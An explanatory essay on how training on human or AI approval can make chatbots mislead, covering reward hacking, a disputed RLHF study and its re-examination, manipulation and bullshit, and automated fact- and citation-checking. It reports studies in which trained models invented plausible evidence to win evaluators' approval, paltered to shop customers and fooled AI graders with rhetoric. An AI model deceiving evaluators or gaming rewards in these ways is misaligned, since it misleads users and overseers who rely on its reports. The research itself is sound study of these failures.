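A chatbot that writes plainly and is right half the time gets 55% approval. If it became right every time but still wrote plainly, it would get 70%. If it became polished but no more accurate, it would get 80%. Training would therefore favour polish, even if nobody wanted a misleading chatbot. Polish would also raise the false positive rate, the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that raters accept, from 40% to 75%. Once the chatbot was polished, becoming right every time would add only 5 points to its approval.

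Real reward models also make their own errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes how a chatbot in training can exploit these errors to score highly while moving away from what people want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. People will notice and reject the result if it is gibberish, but they may accept it if the reward model's flaws match its raters' weaknesses.

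### A study that claimed to show this, and its re-examination

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training led models to mislead human evaluators. In a reading task, a version of Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about long stories and articles and argued for its answers. In a programming task, a model wrote short programs to solve set problems.

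For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups could therefore check more than the answer itself, but three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

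| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. To compare false positive rates fairly, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the later answers, so a few gullible evaluators could not explain the result. Reduced effort could not explain it either, since readers used the full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

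The trained models' errors were also less obvious. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented for wrong answers was more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

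In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code of the study, which they had originally planned to build on. They reproduced its main pattern in the reading task, where the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause appeared to be missing text. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it found that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers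 against the story.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general-preference reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which handles longer texts, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the chatbot could not learn to answer the questions, but some other difference between the setups must help explain why its accuracy fell in the original experiment. Chandna and colleagues also counted only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, while Wen and colleagues were looking for approval that grew out of proportion to correctness.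 Reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance could still fit Wen and colleagues' definition.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading setting or the programming experiment. Each run with full passages took eight specialised processors about three days, a lot for an academic budget. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that misled the students. But they doubted that these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

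The original researchers defended the design as realistic, saying that common training software shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones, even if the leading laboratories can. They had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is open to debate.

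The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the chatbot. Raters often judge answers whose sources they have not read, and a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of this. But a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide the relevant paragraphs from the chatbot. The original paper also presented its methods as standard practice without mentioning that either model lacked the passage.

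Human evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the chatbot was trained with RLHF, and the re-examination does not cast doubt on that measurement. But the study is poor evidence that RLHF has this effect when the chatbot and the reward model can both see the evidence. It is better evidence about training on text-only judgements, because the reward model for its reading task could make only that kind of judgement.

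### Other evidence for the mechanism

Chandna and colleagues accept that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has happened in products trained on feedback from users, but they think the size of the effect remains unknown when models are trained on paid annotators' ratings.

AI ratings can also diverge from accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it based on AI evaluators' judgments. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with more training while the reward kept rising.

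Combining several evaluators' verdicts made the reward steadier but did not prevent the fall in accuracy. The model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even though the solutions were wrong. Evaluators with the same weakness will agree on the same wrong answer, so their agreement adds no evidence, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru. Accuracy improved at first, so the ratings were useful to developers for a while, but only a separate count of correct answers could show when they stopped being useful.

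The result was milder in political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness slightly lowered the share of accurate claims. Together with the mathematics result, this makes the general mechanism credible. Neither result shows how often ordinary RLHF makes a chatbot better at misleading people.

### Detectors of persuasive language and AI judges

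In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as detectors of persuasive writing. The source texts were news articles, diplomats' social media posts and Reddit arguments that people had already labelled as persuasive or not. The same four models paraphrased the persuasive texts, made their persuasion stronger or subtler, or wrote new persuasive texts from a one-sentence summary. The resulting collection has about 65,000 texts in six languages.

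The researchers scored the detectors with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are persuasive) with recall (the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On English texts written by people, the detectors had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.76. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that labelled every text persuasive would score 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The detectors beat that score on the news articles and diplomats' posts, but none did noticeably better on the Reddit arguments.

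Scores were about 10% higher on persuasive texts that AI had written freely from a summary, probably because the persuasion was very obvious. They were about 20% lower on subtle rewrites. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the news articles fell from 0.74 for the human texts to 0.40 for the subtle rewrites. These rewrites used "might" more often, so a hedge that a reader takes as honest doubt can also make persuasion less noticeable.

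Even a perfect detector of persuasion would not detect errors, because the labels in these tests record whether a text tries to persuade, not whether it is true. The detector should flag a passionate, accurate appeal to get vaccinated, but probably not the paracetamol answer with the wrong limit of twelve tablets, which contains only plain instructions. For the subtle rewrites, the researchers told the models to keep the content and meaning the same, so the detectors' results could change while the truth of the text did not.

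Persuasive wording can affect an AI judge's verdict even when the judge is grading answers for correctness. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that AI judges gave wrong mathematical solutions higher scores when rhetoric was added to them.

People who supervise AI judges catch only some of the judges' errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. An objection was therefore good evidence of an error, but approval was much weaker evidence that an assessment was right.

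AI judges can do better when they have something to compare an answer with. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges checked answers against the source passages. The researchers reviewed 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have wrongly flagged a good answer, and found no clear false alarms. In 22 of the cases, the judge had found a real error that the researchers' labels did not cover.

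## What separates honest persuasion from manipulation

Suppose a health service sends this message to people over 65: "Last winter Margaret had shingles. For six weeks she couldn't bear the touch of her own nightdress. In a trial with 15,000 people, this vaccine prevented nine out of ten cases. 'I recommend it to all my patients over 65,' says Dr Reid, a family doctor." A company then copies the message, changing only "vaccine" to "supplement". The vaccine works as well as described, but the supplement does nothing and nobody has ever tested it.

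Each part of the message persuades readers in the same way in both versions. Margaret's story makes them want to avoid an illness they may never have had. The trial gives them a reason to think the product would protect them, and Dr Reid's recommendation suggests that someone competent has looked into it. A detector of persuasive language would have no basis for flagging one version and passing the other.

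A regulator could block the supplement message by banning patient stories, statistics and endorsements, but the ban would also block the vaccine message. Health services would have to recommend a vaccine without describing the disease, saying how well the vaccine works or mentioning that doctors support it. A similar rule for schools would stop a history teacher from reading out a soldier's letter. False beliefs would also become harder to correct, since AI models have talked people out of conspiracy theories with the same sort of detailed argument they use to promote those theories.

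### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree widely about how to define it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. Three cases help to compare the main definitions:

- A doctor once treated a patient who lost the sight of one eye to shingles. She tells that story to someone who is unsure about the vaccine.
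- A salesman announces, "I earn a commission, and I'm going to do my best to sell you this supplement." He then repeats the message about Margaret, knowing that there was no trial.
- A neighbour believes the company's message and passes it on to a friend.

Most people would probably call the salesman manipulative, but not the doctor or the neighbour.

One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal advert would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, because it would make someone want a drink without giving them anything to think about. Nobody in the three cases does that. Even the salesman needs his customer to reason, because she has to infer from the trial that the supplement would protect her. The definition is so strict that it also excludes guilt trips and emotional blackmail. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation,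 which includes the salesman's use of Margaret's story, but also the doctor's story, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording for that reason influences patients without their noticing. The doctor and the neighbour are not manipulative by this definition, because they are open about what they are doing. But the salesman is also open about his aim. A defender could reply that he still hides the fact that there was no trial. That reply covers deception, but not nagging or peer pressure, which people notice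 easily and still call manipulative.

In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of *trickery*, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The salesman therefore manipulates his customer despite his announcement, because he wants her to believe in a trial that never happened. The doctor isn't manipulating anyone as long as the fear she causes is in proportion to the danger, but she would be if she implied that most people with shingles go blind.

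Whether the neighbour is manipulating her friend depends on whose standards count. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, and by those she is not, because she thinks the message is true. Philosophers who prefer objective standards seem to have to call her a manipulator, because the belief she passes on is false.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential but rejects it. A common objection is that people can manipulate others by nagging or peer pressure without tricking them. Noggle's newer account (2025) covers these cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a *mistake*. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way, since a parent might sensibly decide that buying their teenager a new phone is worth it for some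 peace.

Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk define manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. For Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Klenk, a manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the person being influenced. The salesman is a manipulator because he would tell Margaret's story whether or not the supplement worked. The doctor tells her story because it illustrates a real risk, and she would drop it if the vaccine proved useless. The neighbour is not a manipulator if she took some care over whether the message was true.

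This *indifference* account fits the three cases best. But suppose an official at the health service chose the vaccine message only because it raised uptake in a pilot, and never asked whether the figures were right. By Klenk's definition, the official manipulated the public, even though every word of the message was true. Some people will find that too harsh, while others will agree with it because the official would have sent the message just as readily if it had been false.

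### Lying and bullshit

Suppose three shop owners post the supplement message word for word. Ann knows there was no trial. Bill doesn't know whether there was one and doesn't care, as long as the supplement sells. Carla believes there was one because the manufacturer showed her a forged report.

Ann is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. Carla makes the same false statement without lying, because she believes it. A lie can also be true by accident. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him.

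Bill is doing what the philosopher Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, calls bullshitting. A liar must attend to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose and hides that he doesn't care whether it is true. Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing, because the fault in a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how it was made".

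A customer who reads the three posts cannot tell which owner is the liar, which is the bullshitter and which is the dupe without knowing what each one believed, had checked and wanted. On the trickery and indifference accounts, a reader also cannot identify manipulation from the text alone.

### Whether a language model can have the relevant intentions

If a chatbot wrote the supplement message, it is unclear whether it could have anything like Ann's knowledge or Bill's indifference. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of regard for truth, and that it may also produce "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to their paper, objects to applying Frankfurt's partly moral category to a system that is not an agent.

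A machine easily meets the definition of soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of regard for truth. A thermometer has no regard for truth, but people can rely on a good one because its reading depends on the temperature. It may likewise be more useful to ask what a language model's statements depend on than whether the model has any regard for truth.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned that question into a measurement. They treat the probability that a model assigns to a statement as its "effective belief", and compare it with whether the model asserts the statement to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

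BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the probabilities and the assertions over many statements. If a model asserts what it rates as probable and denies what it rates as improbable, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A systematic liar would have an *r* close to −1, so its index would also be close to 0. The index approaches 1 when a model's assertions have little to do with its probabilities, as with Bill.

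The researchers tested models as assistants in a simulated online shop. A customer wanted a feature, such as 5G on a phone, but could see only the prices. The assistant had information about whether the cheapest product had the feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small open model, told customers that the cheapest product had it, before and after RLHF training to satisfy users immediately.

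| Assistant's information about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29, and the researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about the products. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's replies the top satisfaction rating. But paltering, or misleading with true statements, became more common and harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

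The models were small and are now old, and their training rewarded satisfaction at the time of the conversation, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The probabilities may not amount to beliefs, but the link between the model's information and its statements weakened either way. Nobody could have measured this from a single reply, because the index requires many statements and access to the model's probabilities.

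The people who build a system have intentions, but they may not have chosen its methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries different messages and keeps those that increase sales or votes. Without anyone planning it, the algorithm could end up using messages that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would call such influence "manipulation-like" and reserve "manipulation" for agents with intentions. Another option is to hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent it.

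Klenk's account applies to such algorithms without assuming that machines have minds. For instance, the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to select persuasive replies did not assess whether a reply gave good reasons, so the selection was indifferent in Klenk's sense even when the chosen reply was accurate.

Researchers can also define manipulation by its effect on the audience. They could show the supplement message to one group and not to another, and test which group made better decisions about shingles. This avoids the puzzle about machine intentions and is probably the better approach for protecting users. But the salesman's pitch and the neighbour's sincere mistake could have the same effect, so to decide who is to blame, people still need to know what the developers and the company knew and what they chose to reward.

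### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes manipulative output from rationally persuasive output. Manipulative output is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage how they make decisions. Rationally persuasive output relies instead on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The definition of manipulative output does not mention what the AI intends.

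The researchers separate *process harm*, which comes from how the persuasion works, from *outcome harm*, which comes from what people do as a result. Honest persuasion can lead to outcome harm without any process harm. For example, an AI might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation involves process harm even if everything turns out well. If the health service had invented its trial and the vaccine happened to work, readers would have got the protection they wanted, but they would have relied on made-up evidence when deciding.

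Not all philosophers accept that this harms people's autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that some manipulation, as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. A defender of process harm can reply that choosing freely is not enough. Someone who buys the supplement to avoid shingles makes her own choice, but because the information is false, she does not get the protection she wanted.

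El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm, partly because outcomes vary between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They list features of AI systems that contribute to persuasion, including politeness, flattery, personalisation and false claims of expertise, but several of these are as useful for honest persuasion as for manipulation. The researchers see little inherent process harm in personalisation, since a good adviser also chooses the reasons that matter to each client.

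They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames the client about their body. A reasonable argument can also become manipulative if its audience can't follow it. Their example is an argument full of technical terms the listener doesn't understand, which resembles rational persuasion but gives that listener no reasons.

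### Whether AI persuasion is welcome

The psychologist Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees the recent experiments as good news about human rationality. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts and evidence persuaded people most, and personalisation added little. Stafford concludes that there are no magic words for changing people's minds. Language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. The difference is that they can hold so many conversations at once.

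Stafford compares the fear of AI persuasion to a fear of books. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and readers have learned not to trust every book. He expects that people persuaded by a chatbot will also hear from the other side, and that they will likewise learn not to trust models that turn out to be unreliable. He acknowledges that the more persuasive models are less accurate, and that this resembles bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

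In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries even about the best case, in which AI gives people genuine reasons for conclusions that its owners sincerely hold. AI can produce persuasive arguments in huge numbers, but only people with enough money and technical resources can build it. A few powerful actors could therefore dominate the supply of arguments that everyone else uses to discuss politics and morality. A message that changes one mind in a hundred changes 100 minds among 10,000 readers and 100,000 among 10 million.

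In the draft, McKenna judges AI to be about as persuasive as humans and doubts that it will become much more so. AI has since out-persuaded skilled human persuaders in experiments, which makes the concern more pressing, though the argument never depended on AI having an advantage. El-Sayed and colleagues also worry about scale, because no human reviews most chatbot conversations and a long series of them could change someone's views in steps too small to notice.

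Both sides could be right about the same conversation. A chatbot might give a voter ten accurate facts in favour of a policy, and the voter might be right to find them convincing. But the voter would still be worse informed overall if nobody could afford to supply the facts against it. Stafford's optimism depends partly on whether opposing arguments reach the same people. It also depends on people finding out when a model is wrong, and participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did so only when they were given feedback.

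### What the EU rules require

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the 2023 draft of the ban, and the adopted article keeps its main conditions. The table applies those conditions to the company that sells the supplement, assuming it uses an AI system to write and send its messages.

| Condition for the ban | Evidence a regulator would need |
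|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Whether the trial took place and Dr Reid exists, and how the company instructed or trained the system |
| The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | The company's internal targets, and tests of what readers believed before and after the message |
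| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Purchases and vaccinations among similar people who did and did not receive the message |
| The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Whether buyers skipped the vaccine, and what happened to them |

None of this evidence is in the message. The words "objective or effect" mean that a regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort people's decisions. But "purposefully" may be hard to apply to a system that learned a manipulative technique in training without anyone asking for it.

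The ban also requires significant harm, so process harm alone is not enough. Wasting £20 on the supplement would probably not count as significant harm, but losing the sight of an eye after relying on it instead of the vaccine probably would. The many small shifts in opinion that worry McKenna might never cause significant harm to any one person.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits signatories that develop the most capable models to assess and reduce several large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. To assess that risk, developers have to test how their models can influence an audience, and they can start before any particular message reaches the public.

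## Checking claims, sources and omissions

To apply the EU ban to the supplement message, a regulator would have to find out whether the trial took place and whether Dr Reid exists. Fact-checkers do this by splitting a text into claims and comparing each one with outside evidence. Researchers have automated much of the process since 2023, but the automated systems are better at finding false statements than at detecting omissions.

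### How claim checking works

Most systems follow five steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Discard anything that evidence could not confirm or refute, such as greetings, questions and matters of taste.
3. Retrieve evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A checker with a patient leaflet would accept three of the four claims in the answer that allowed twelve paracetamol tablets a day. Only the daily limit would be rejected, so the answer would score 75%. An answer with the right limit but wrong advice about the pharmacist would also score 75%, though it would be far less dangerous. The score is therefore of little use without a list of the failed claims.

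Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked chatbots for short biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. They split each sentence into single pieces of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Freelancers removed irrelevant pieces and labelled the rest. The score of a text is

score = claims that the source supports ÷ claims checked

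ChatGPT scored 58% on average, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia nearly meet these conditions. The formula also favours texts that make few claims, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and refusals next to the score.

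The freelancers cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automated checkers. For each chatbot, the best checker's score was within two percentage points of the human score. An average can be this accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones can cancel out.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running a series of searches for each fact and judging the fact from the snippets in the results. Some newer systems check only part of a text. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs an AI checker to concentrate on core statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people, and to label each one right, wrong or unknown.

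How a checker counts unknown claims can change a text's score considerably. If the checker finds six claims right, one wrong and three unknown, the text scores 60% when unknown claims count as failures and 86% when the checker leaves them out. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) warns that failing to verify a claim is not evidence that it is false.

### How often automated checkers agree with people

Automated checkers do well on some kinds of claims. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a checker agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of 1,000 claims. Most disagreements involved ambiguous or compound claims, or incomplete evidence. In *Peerify* (2026), automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from reviews of scientific papers.

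Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.87 for the peer-review claims. But *Beyond fabrication*, which examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents, found a kappa of only 0.55 between an AI checker and human labels. Two human annotators reached 0.89 and 0.96 with each other.

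High agreement can also hide missed errors. If 90% of claims are true, a checker that approves everything will be right 90% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The checker that approves everything then scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems reach about 79.5% on a collection of 29,320 claims, even with the source document supplied.

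Hobbs and Hinson tested two AI models individually and found that they accepted almost 90% of the supported claims but missed a third of the unsupported ones. Their own system, which combines three models, missed 23% of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected more of the supported ones. The improvement in catching unsupported claims was largest for news summaries that were mostly right with one wrong detail, like the paracetamol answer. One model alone caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summary claims, and the combination caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson sell this system, but they have published its verdicts so that others can recalculate the score.

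Long research reports are harder to check. Huang and colleagues found that SAFE correctly judged 55.9% of the claims in a set of AI-written reports. By their figures, about 60% of those claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have done slightly better. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims, often because the search snippets did not contain the evidence. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about their details. It correctly judged 83.4% of claims using GPT-4.1 and 87.2% using GPT-5.

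Specialists' judgments are not a dependable standard for checking reports, even in their own fields. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level researchers reports in their fields and hid test claims with known answers among the other claims. Most of the test claims contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, and 90.9% after reviewing the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers in turn.

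Two of those three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so it helped shape the labels that the researchers later used to score it. Its score may therefore be too high. On two collections labelled by other teams, it agreed with 85% and 82% of the labels.

### Whether the sources exist, support the text and were used

A true claim can have a citation that does not support it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, therefore requires separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The checker may not count support from other sources in favor of a bad citation.

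The easiest check is whether a cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems. The researchers counted an address as probably invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of addresses met both conditions, depending on the system. When the researchers gave three models a link-checking tool, dead links fell to under 1%, though the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% because of paywalls, blocked access and similar problems.

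A working link may lead to the wrong page, and a reference can be correct in every detail but irrelevant. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49% of the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines had fully correct details. It treats that figure as an upper limit on their reliability, because nobody checked whether the cited papers supported the claims.

An early study of support covered four AI search engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers to 1,450 queries. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The systems whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the least accurate citations:

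| System | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that supported their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% |

The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on four systems whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. The researchers attribute it to some systems copying closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate even when the copied text did not answer the question. Bing Chat, for example, copied passages about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society.

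Those products are now old, but newer models still have trouble with citations. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the medical statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and asked them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The share of claims with an exact quotation that fully supported them ranged from 13% to 78%.

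Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. For most of the rest, the quotation lacked a detail that was in the claim. For example, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation did not mention when to start. When an AI judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85%, so the model had read much of the missing evidence but had not quoted it. Zhang and colleagues add that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date.

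*When fluency outpaces provenance* proposes also asking whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used an AI judge to examine 761,495 citations from ten models. It classified 30.6% as misrepresenting the cited page and 27.1% as using an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources in only 8% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42%, while a Claude Haiku model used unsuitable sources in 30% and misrepresented the page in only 12%. A reader who checked only the reputation of the sources would have trusted GPT-5 too much.

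The hardest thing to check is whether the model used the source at all, because it can write the same sentence from a document or from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited.

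That decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document, and less on the model's internal representation of its answer. The model could therefore have produced an answer from memory and then cited a document that happened to match. The experiment covered one small model and mostly simple questions, so larger systems may work differently.

Someone who controls the documents can run a cruder test without looking inside the model. In the museum example, they could change the closing time on the website from five to six and ask the chatbot again. If it still answered "five", it would not be relying on the website.

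### Five true sentences and a false conclusion

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether an invented maths course called Brightpath is worth paying for, and it replies:

> Brightpath is a 12-week online maths course for 11-year-olds. In a 2025 trial, 1,000 pupils took it. Their average test score rose from 52 to 64. Nine in ten of their parents said they would recommend it. More than 300 schools now use it.

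Every sentence is true, but the researchers randomly assigned another 1,000 pupils in the trial to ordinary lessons, and their average rose from 52 to 65. Brightpath did not make children better at maths than they would have been without it.

A claim checker could split the reply into ten claims: Brightpath is a maths course, it is online, it lasts 12 weeks, it is for 11-year-olds, the trial took place in 2025, 1,000 pupils took the course, they started at 52, they finished at 64, nine in ten parents would recommend it, and over 300 schools use it. The evidence supports all ten, so the reply scores 100%. If the chatbot cited the trial report for the results, those citations would pass too. The report also contains the other group's scores, but the checker doesn't need them to confirm any of the ten claims.

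A reply like this could be paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from staying silent, because a palterer actively creates a false impression. In the paper's negotiation experiments, people who paltered tended to point out that their statements were true, while the people they misled objected to the false impression. A claim-checking score measures only whether the statements are true.

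If Brightpath's makers knew the full results when they wrote the reply, they paltered, meaning they used true statements to mislead. A chatbot might produce the same five sentences by summarising the company's website, without intending to mislead, and the parent would be just as wrong. Three tests would detect the problem in either case.

The parent will conclude that Brightpath improves children's maths. This conclusion isn't in the reply, so it was missing from the ten claims. A checker can add it as an eleventh claim and look for evidence, which leads to the comparison in the trial. The conclusion needs its own verdict, because the reply would still score 91% if the conclusion were the only incorrect claim.

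Readers can look for omissions by listing what complete evidence would contain. To find out whether a course works, a researcher would want the results of similar pupils who did not take it, how pupils were assigned to the groups, how many dropped out, and scores from some months later. The reply contains none of these. It is best to write the list before reading the reply, since a reader who has just seen the rise from 52 to 64 may feel the question is settled.

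**The most important omissions to look for are facts that would reverse the reader's belief.** Most omissions from a short answer are harmless. If 2% of pupils had dropped out, the parent would have little reason to reconsider. But if pupils without Brightpath improved just as much, the improvement would not be evidence that the course works. The comparison group is therefore the first thing to look up.

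A careful reader can apply many of these tests to the text alone, but the score of 65 appears only in the trial report. *RCMN* (2026) found a similar limit in AI models that saw only a claim and its context. The models could often work out how readers would interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when it did so by leaving information out.

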